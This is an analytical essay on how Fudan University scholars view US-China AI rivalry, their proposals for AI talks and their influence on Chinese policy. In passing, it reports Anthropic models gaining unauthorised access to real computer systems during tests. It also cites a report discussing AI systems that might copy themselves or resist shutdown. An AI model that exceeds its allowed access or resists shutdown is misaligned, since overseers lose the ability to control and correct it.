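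Chinese and American researchers also write papers together, contribute to the same open-source projects and test their models on the same benchmarks. Cai hopes this gives each country a more accurate picture of what the other can do.

The last restraint is that power over AI is dispersed. No country or company controls every layer from chips to applications. Once Meta publishes a model's weights, researchers and arms makers anywhere can use them, so no government can easily shut its rivals out. The rivalry is also spread over many fields, including standards and ethics, which Cai thinks makes it less likely to erupt in any one of them.

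She calls the result "symbiotic rivalry" (共生性竞争). The two countries compete hard, but within a shared system of supply chains, risks and technical communities, and their need to keep that system working limits how far they can take the competition.

Cai contrasts this with a theory in which a shift in power leads almost automatically to war. Allison's claim is more modest. By his count, four of sixteen comparable rivalries ended without war, so he could accept much of her conclusion. The idea depends on whether the restraints are strong enough to matter and whether they will last.

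### Are the restraints weakening?

Both governments are trying to depend less on each other. The United States restricts chips, and China promotes replacements. Shortly before November 2026, Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. But Microsoft had already made DeepSeek's R1 model available to its cloud customers, according to People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). This gives Cai some support, since commercial ties can survive even when official ones break down.

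Her advice to Beijing is harder to reconcile with her theory. She first recommends that China become self-sufficient in chips, models and data platforms to reduce the risks of relying on others. But if Chinese companies no longer needed American technology, Beijing would have less to lose from a complete break. She also wants China to participate more in global research and open-source projects, which would preserve some of the ties that her first recommendation weakens.

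Cai's position is defensible, because dependence restrains both sides only if they depend on each other to a similar degree. She notes that the United States and its allies control more than 90% of the supply of advanced chipmaking equipment, and she cites Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's idea of "weaponized interdependence", in which whoever controls the key points of a network can coerce everyone else. Some Chinese self-reliance might make the relationship more equal and so more stable, but Cai doesn't say how much would be enough, which this defence requires.

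The technical communities are under strain too. In their 2026 paper, Cai and Wang Yibo write that AI is drifting towards "parallel systems", as countries train models on different data and adopt technology stacks that do not work well together. They say Trump's order on foreign influence at American universities has affected open exchange and joint research. In *Divergence without divorce* (2025), the Chinese scholars Chen and Chen also blame American decoupling for fragmenting global research. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the hopes Cai expressed a year earlier.

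Shared risks give the United States and China a reason to cooperate, but so far this has led to few binding commitments. The Bletchley Declaration, for example, was voluntary. The dispersal of power through open models looks more durable, because nobody can take back a model's weights once they are published. But Cai also warns that people could quickly turn open models into weapons. Dispersal may stop one country from dominating AI without making war less likely.

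Symbiotic rivalry is therefore a fair description of relations in 2025, but it is less convincing as a forecast because it depends on ties that both governments are trying to loosen. Cai has encouraged China to do so.

### Little on AGI itself

Scholars at Fudan University's Center for American Studies have published very little on AGI by name. None of the recent papers listed on the center's home page has "AGI" or "superintelligence" in its title.

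In her Thucydides article, Cai names loss of control and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as threats to humanity's survival. Superintelligence appears only in that sentence. She returns briefly to loss of control when she discusses the Bletchley Declaration, warning that the harm from a runaway model would spread quickly and that no country could bear the risk alone. She calls for minimal safety agreements between rivals, but doesn't discuss how people might lose control or when it might happen. She also cites two RAND papers on the national security problems of AGI, but uses them to support points about first strikes and online propaganda. Most of the article is about national power, trade and standards.

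Cai and Wang Yibo mention AGI once, as a risk that people around the world now debate. They worry that American companies are neglecting safety as they race, making loss of control more likely. Their main subject, though, is how Trump's policies are affecting the balance of power and international rules.

Other Chinese scholars have written more about artificial general intelligence (AGI) than the centre's have. Yang Qingfeng, a professor at Fudan's Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future, led a report that treats artificial superintelligence as an increasingly pressing reality. In *ASI*, Yang (2025) discusses systems that might copy themselves or resist being shut down, and admits that this is a minority view. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, also in Shanghai, is more sceptical. In *China-US AGI Development Should Not Be Framed as a Simple Binary Opposition*, Lu (2026) complains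 that industry has defined AGI without an academic consensus and that most forecasts of its arrival are too optimistic. Chinese academics can therefore write about the subject, but the centre's scholars have mostly chosen to write about something else. They specialise in American politics and foreign policy, and may think AGI is for others to study.

Their reticence resembles the government's. Official Chinese statements on AGI tend to be more cautious than the American debate, according to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls it misleading to describe the two countries as racing, because China has put long-term development first. But cautious statements are weak evidence of what Chinese laboratories are doing. *Wuhan’s AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that China's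 top state-funded AI institutes are exploring their own routes to AGI, including embodying AI in the physical world.

The omission leaves the strongest argument for racing unanswered. Americans who believe that the first country to build AGI will gain lasting dominance won't find shared supply chains very reassuring. Cai comes close to their premise when she writes that leads in AI reinforce themselves, but she never considers what would happen to symbiotic rivalry if one country fell too far behind to catch up.

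### From scarcity to diffusion

Cai's view of the contest may explain why AGI gets so little space. In the August interview, she says that competition over AI is moving "from one governed by scarcity to one governed by diffusion". The best models used to be rare, so countries competed to have them. Now that good models spread quickly, countries also compete over how fast people adopt AI, how widely they use it and whose systems the rest of the world builds on.

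She associates the United States with extending what AI can do and China with using it in factories, hospitals and public services, but she warns against treating the division as sharp. Americans are now working on power grids and industrial uses, while China is investing in chips and basic research. American private investment in AI was about 23 times China's in 2025, but she notes that this excludes Chinese state funds and public infrastructure.

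Some American observers also look beyond the frontier. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes the United States as "obsessed" with AGI. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes a JPMorgan analysis that found the summer's Chinese open-weight models came close to the American frontier and cost much less to run. Much like Cai, the bank judged that the United States still led in capability while China competed on cost, openness and distribution.

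Cai acknowledges that chips, compute and military uses of AI remain scarce and strategically important despite diffusion. If one country has a model such as Mythos, which can find and combine software flaws better than professional hackers, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal to its armed forces. For a hospital choosing a system to summarise patients' records, price and reliability probably matter more. Cai's argument is strongest for commercial competition, whereas American officials who want tight controls are usually thinking about military competition.

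### Xin Qiang and the debate about slowing down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the leading laboratories must improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk agreed within hours, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would take similar steps, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Three days before the essay, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.

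Trump rejected the warnings. He said the United States was "leading China in AI" and that whoever wins the AI race "wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for some guardrails but said Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety.

Xin Qiang, a deputy director of the centre, responded on 14 September in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes Xin as saying that Americans fear China will catch up faster if they slow down or regulate. As a result, Xin argued, they focus more on containing China, while safety and long-term risks are "in danger of being pushed aside". Xin called this "a rather narrow way of looking at AI development" and said a winner-takes-all approach would make it harder to agree on common rules.

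Trump's and Johnson's remarks support Xin's argument, since both men weighed the case for regulation against the need to stay ahead of China. Xin also took the risks more seriously than some of the newspaper's other commentators, who dismissed the proposed slowdown as a ploy to hold China back.

But Xin's comments leave out what China would do. Amodei wanted democratic countries to slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead, and told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down as well. Xin said that AI governance should not lock in existing advantages or restrain other countries' development. By that principle, China would have reason to refuse any slowdown that left it behind, while the United States has little reason to accept one that lets China catch up, so each can blame the other for the deadlock.

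China's record on safety is mixed. Developers must pass government safety and content reviews before releasing a model, but the rules do not cover later changes. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) also cites industry observers who say many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have focused on capability instead. If the observers are right, American chip controls may be making Chinese models less safe as well as less capable.

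### What they would do

Zhao proposes sorting technology into basic research, commercial uses and sensitive military uses, and pursuing dialogue on each separately and gradually. Presumably a dispute over weapons would then be less likely to halt cooperation among scientists. Zhao (2026), in *China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition*, also recommends talks on biosecurity and on AI in nuclear command and control, and wants the two countries to supply more AI-related public goods to developing countries. Cai's point about dual-use technology complicates the sorting, since a basic research result in AI can become a product and then a weapon.

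Cai organises her proposals around shared dangers. In the interview she names four areas of cooperation: strategic security, risk governance, public goods and global governance.

She thinks the most urgent task is to stop AI from making military misjudgements more likely, above all by confirming that people will keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi agreed on that principle in November 2024, so confirming it would be a modest first step. She also wants the two countries to discuss a ban on using AI to attack hospitals, power grids and nuclear plants.

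On risk governance, she suggests shared methods for testing whether a model contains malicious code, makes biological or chemical weapons easier to build, or acts against people's goals while carrying out a task. That last test is the closest she comes in the interview to discussing the control of advanced AI. She also suggests that each country notify the other of serious model accidents and technical failures. China's ambassador Xie Feng said the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, in an interview reported in ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026).

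The public goods would include disaster warnings and work on climate and health. She also wants China and the United States to work through the United Nations to help poorer countries get compute and data.

McGuire, the former Biden official who wants tighter chip controls, thinks Beijing sees such talks mainly as a way to get technology and catch up. He cites the one official AI dialogue held under Biden, in 2024. He says the Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared dangers, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He also argues that nobody could verify an agreement to limit AI and that China would probably break it.

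Cai would address this kind of worry by keeping sensitive technology out of the talks. She does not expect early cooperation on core model capabilities, training data, advanced chips or military uses, and says the areas she has chosen do not require either country to open up its most sensitive technology. This answer works well for accident notices and nuclear pledges, because neither would help China build a better model. It works less well for joint safety testing, because experts who compare ways of finding dangerous abilities may learn something about how to produce them. The two governments would therefore have to choose the tests carefully.

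Verification is a bigger problem. Cai argues in the Thucydides article that rivals cannot see what each other's models can do, which would make it hard to check a promise to limit those models. An emergency channel is useful even without such inspection, although a government could still hide an accident.

McGuire would accept talks confined to safety, and he agrees that both countries have an interest in keeping terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. That overlaps with much of Cai's list. But McGuire insists that the United States keep export controls off the agenda and tighten them during the talks. Chinese negotiators raised those controls the last time the two sides met under Biden.

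## How far they influence Chinese policy

Cai and Zhao give Beijing a lot of advice, but it is hard to tell whether Beijing follows it. The centre's scholars meet officials regularly and appear often in state media, which gives them a chance to influence policy but does not show that they have changed a decision. Two of their proposals, one on AI talks and one on chip controls, were close enough to government action to check for influence, but there is no clear evidence that either had an effect.

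### Access to officials

The most formal tie is between the Foreign Ministry and Fudan's Institute of International Studies, which Wu heads along with the centre. In August 2025 the ministry named the institute a "Key Cooperative Research Institute for Policy Studies" for a fifth term, covering 2025–2027. The institute has held the title since 2013. According to Fudan University's *IIS Fudan is Appointed by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2025), the institute has "consistently aligned its research agenda" with the ministry's priorities and needs.

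Fudan University's Center for American Studies says its staff receive invitations from the ministry to expert meetings and work on national policy research projects. In 2015 the centre led the effort to set up a joint research centre on the "new model" of relations between major countries, one of Xi's slogans. The Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences was among the partners.

The ministry also sends Wu to the United States. In November 2018, shortly after the midterm elections, he led a ministry-commissioned delegation to Chicago and Washington that included Song Guoyou and officials from the department that handles North America. They met election officials, business people and think-tank scholars, according to Fudan University's *The delegation of experts and scholars led by Professor WU Xinbo* (2018). Fudan University's *Prof. Wu Xinbo Brings an Expert Delegation* (2012) describes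 a similar trip that Wu made with Xin and Song after the 2012 presidential election. In June 2024, another election year, Wu's delegation visited the State Department's China office and the House of Representatives, according to Fudan University's *Prof. Wu Xinbo Leads Ministry of Foreign Affairs Expert Delegation* (2024).

On these trips the scholars mainly gather information about American politics. This may be their greatest influence on policy, since Chinese officials base their decisions partly on what they expect from Washington.

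It also means that the scholars' mistakes could matter. In *Wu Xinbo on Trump's China visit* (Jia, 2026), a translation of three interviews from May, Wu describes the new stability between the two countries as "not temporary, but strategic and sustainable". He expected American technology companies, afraid of losing the Chinese market, to press Washington to ease some of its restrictions. Six months later the United States tightened them. But Wu also warned that American hawks would obstruct better relations and that the midterm elections might bring new problems.

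In China, Wu also hears from Americans through Track II dialogues, which are talks between scholars and former officials held alongside official diplomacy. In the interview that Pekingnology translated, he recalls that the American participants at one such meeting in Beijing in June 2025 began by saying that China's performance in the tariff war had "deeply impressed" them. In March 2025, the centre held the second Jimmy Carter dialogue on US–China relations in Hangzhou, according to Fudan University. The centre's partners were the Carter Center, the US-China Business Council and the Chinese People's Association for Friendship with Foreign Countries.

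Tsinghua University in Beijing has a more specialised channel on AI. Its Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security since October 2019, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026).

Besides supporting the centre through the Education Ministry, the state pays for some of the Fudan scholars' individual papers. The Research Center for Xi Jinping Economic Thought, a state body, funded a study of American policy on scientists and engineers by Zhao and Chen Yutong (2026), *大国竞争下美国科技人才政策的重塑及其影响*. They advise China to train more of its own experts while staying open to foreign cooperation. The grant does not show that anyone acted on the research.

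The most visible sign of Wu's standing came on 14 May 2026, when Xi gave a state dinner for Trump in Beijing. Wu was one of two Chinese scholars there, according to Jia. He sat between a White House aide and the Fox News anchor Bret Baier, and said they were surprised to find a professor there. Zhang reports in *Top Chinese, US Execs Meet at State Dinner as Trump Visits China* that the heads of Lenovo and Xiaomi also attended, so an invitation alone doesn't show influence over foreign policy. It does suggest that Beijing trusts Wu in front of Americans. Beijing may also have wanted him to explain the visit afterwards, which he did on state television the next day.

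### Explaining policy in public

On 3 March 2025 *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published Cai's article "Strengthening International Governance and Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence", according to a Fudan University publications list. Wu gave his long interview of January 2026 to *World Affairs*, whose publisher belongs to the Foreign Ministry. The Center for American Studies lists six comments by its scholars in the *Global Times*, *China Daily* and the state broadcaster CGTN between 10 September and 15 October 2026, including two by Zhao on the same day.

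Much of this work explains what the leadership has already decided. Xi described the "constructive" stability agreed at the summit as having four parts, and Wu explained each to Chinese readers. In September, Zhao was still explaining to CGTN's audience why the phrase mattered.

Shared vocabulary is poor evidence of influence. Xi had already discussed the Thucydides trap in a 2015 speech in Seattle before Cai published an article on whether the two countries could overcome it. Xi opened the Beijing talks with the same question the year after Cai's article. Officials may be more willing to listen in private to a scholar who defends the official line in public, but outsiders cannot check this.

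### Zhao and the return of AI talks

At Fudan's Shanghai Forum in 2026, Zhao said that China and the United States should consider resuming official consultations on AI. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance dated his remarks "05 06, 2026", which probably means 6 May. About a week later, Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

Zhao's idea was not new, though its timing looks impressive. The two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and Zhao was asking them to resume. After Xi and Trump met in Busan in October 2025, both sides said they would continue to advance cooperation on AI, according to Sun Chenghao's chapter in the report by Xiao and colleagues. Xiao Qian, Sun's colleague at Tsinghua, wrote before the Beijing summit that many people expected AI to feature prominently. In Washington, McGuire was already advising Trump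 on how to handle such talks. Governments usually settle the main results of a summit in advance, and a week beforehand would have been very late to add a new one.

Zhao may have made the same suggestion privately months earlier, and public dates can't rule that out. Better evidence would be an official who credited him, or an official text that adopted something distinctive from his proposal, such as his way of dividing technology into separate areas for dialogue. Even that would need care. Lu and Cai (2025), in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, had already suggested separate approaches to basic research, research on risks, civilian uses and security. (This Cai is Cai Yue, a doctoral student at Tongji University, not Cai Cuihong.)

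It is also hard to tell whether Cai Cuihong's proposal for notices of serious AI accidents influenced policy. She made it a month before the September agreement on a channel for AI incidents, but Xiao had called for better communication about such incidents before the May summit. The dates alone do not show which scholar, if any, persuaded the government.

### Wu and the exchange of chips for rare earths

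Wu published his proposal for a grand bargain on 31 December 2025, two months after the Busan meeting. By then the two governments had made a smaller deal of this kind. The United States had paused its rule on affiliates of listed companies, and China had suspended for a year the rare-earth controls it announced on 9 October.

So the essay cannot have inspired the Busan exchange, although Wu could have given officials similar advice beforehand. He wanted a larger exchange in which Washington would remove old restrictions, whereas the two sides at Busan mostly paused new ones.

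There is little sign that Beijing has secured this larger bargain. In *China-US relations are moving toward a more stable new phase*, Wu (2026) lists the main results of the May summit as economic ties, Taiwan, wider dialogue and cooperation on international issues. He mentions no deal on chips. In one of the interviews translated by Jia, Wu says he hopes technology will become an area of progress in the next stage, which suggests it was not one yet.

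Wu wrote the essay in English for an American journal, so he was probably trying to persuade Washington at least as much as Beijing. When a well-connected professor proposes an idea, his government can see how the other side reacts without committing itself. That might explain why Wu is useful to Beijing, but this is a guess, and he could equally have written the essay on his own initiative.

Some Chinese experts are suspicious of the looser chip controls that Wu wants. In the summer of 2025, Washington let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of certain AI chips to China in return for about 15% of the revenue. Lu and Cai argue that this apparent concession served American interests because the sales would take market share from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. They also argue that conditions such as location checks would help Washington track the chips. That summer, Chinese regulators summoned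 Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, so at least some officials shared the suspicion.

### Other advisers, other advice

Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, wants the state to push Chinese AI abroad much harder. In *China's AI Strategy*, a September 2025 essay, he recommends using subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt it, "even at a loss if necessary". He describes this as a land grab. Zhao's idea that China and the United States should help developing countries together would be hard to carry out while the two were racing to occupy those countries' markets.

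Di also has frequent exchanges with officials at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to the biographical note published with his essay. Apart from grants such as Zhao's, the Fudan scholars' documented ties are mostly with the Foreign Ministry. That ministry handles talks with Washington, but economic agencies have more say over support for chipmakers and AI companies. The centre is therefore probably better placed to influence AI diplomacy than industrial policy.

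On diplomacy, the center's main competition comes from Tsinghua. Cai Cuihong would start with military risks, while Sun would reaffirm existing principles on military AI rather than rush into detailed military talks. He points out that the two countries distrust each other and cannot easily verify limits on weapons. He sees more room for cooperation on civilian risks, which he says include loss of control over advanced AI.

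Sun is also more specific than Zhao about nuclear weapons. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control unrealistic. Instead, he suggests that the two sides divide the deployment of weapons and the decision to use them into steps, identify what AI could do wrong at each step, and agree on what neither will allow. An official preparing for talks could use this more readily than a general call to discuss the subject.

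Lu Chuanying of Tongji University disagrees with the centre's scholars mainly about what deserves attention. Cai Cuihong barely discusses AGI, but in another chapter of the report by Xiao and colleagues, Lu calls it a strategic issue that governments cannot leave to the market. He thinks the United States is concentrating its resources on ever more capable models, while China is spreading AI through infrastructure and industry. In his view, the Chinese approach is more stable, but it is harder to coordinate and makes the timing of breakthroughs hard to predict. He adds that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. Fudan's American studies scholars are not an obvious source of advice on the subject if Beijing wants it.

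### Room for criticism

Wu does criticise Chinese policy. At a Fudan seminar in May 2025, he said Beijing had underestimated the likelihood of a trade war in Trump's first term and prepared badly for it. According to China Focus, he added that China had rushed into negotiations, which "played right into Trump's hands". But he was criticising tactics from years earlier, and he went on to praise China's "more seasoned strategy" in the second trade war.

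Cai Cuihong's list of China's weaknesses in AI is more current. Like Wu, though, she advises China on how to better pursue its existing goals. She does not question whether technological self-reliance is the right goal.

Wu is just as close to the official position on Taiwan. In his interviews after the state dinner, he repeated Beijing's demands that the United States stop selling arms to the island and clearly oppose its independence. He told *World Affairs* that Washington should ask how to protect its interests during reunification, not how to prevent it.

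Di goes somewhat further, writing that AI is dividing humanity into people who control it and people under its control, and that the gap between their lives shows whether a country's socialism is genuine. He doesn't apply this test to China, but his readers could.

Wu and Cai may simply agree with Beijing's aims, as many American China specialists agree with Washington's. They also have reason to be careful, because they could lose ministry work and their place in state media if they dissented openly. They might argue more freely in confidential reports. Their public support for an official position is therefore weak evidence that the position is right. Cai's warning that American pressure will not automatically make China stronger deserves more weight, because the opposite claim would have been easier for her to make.
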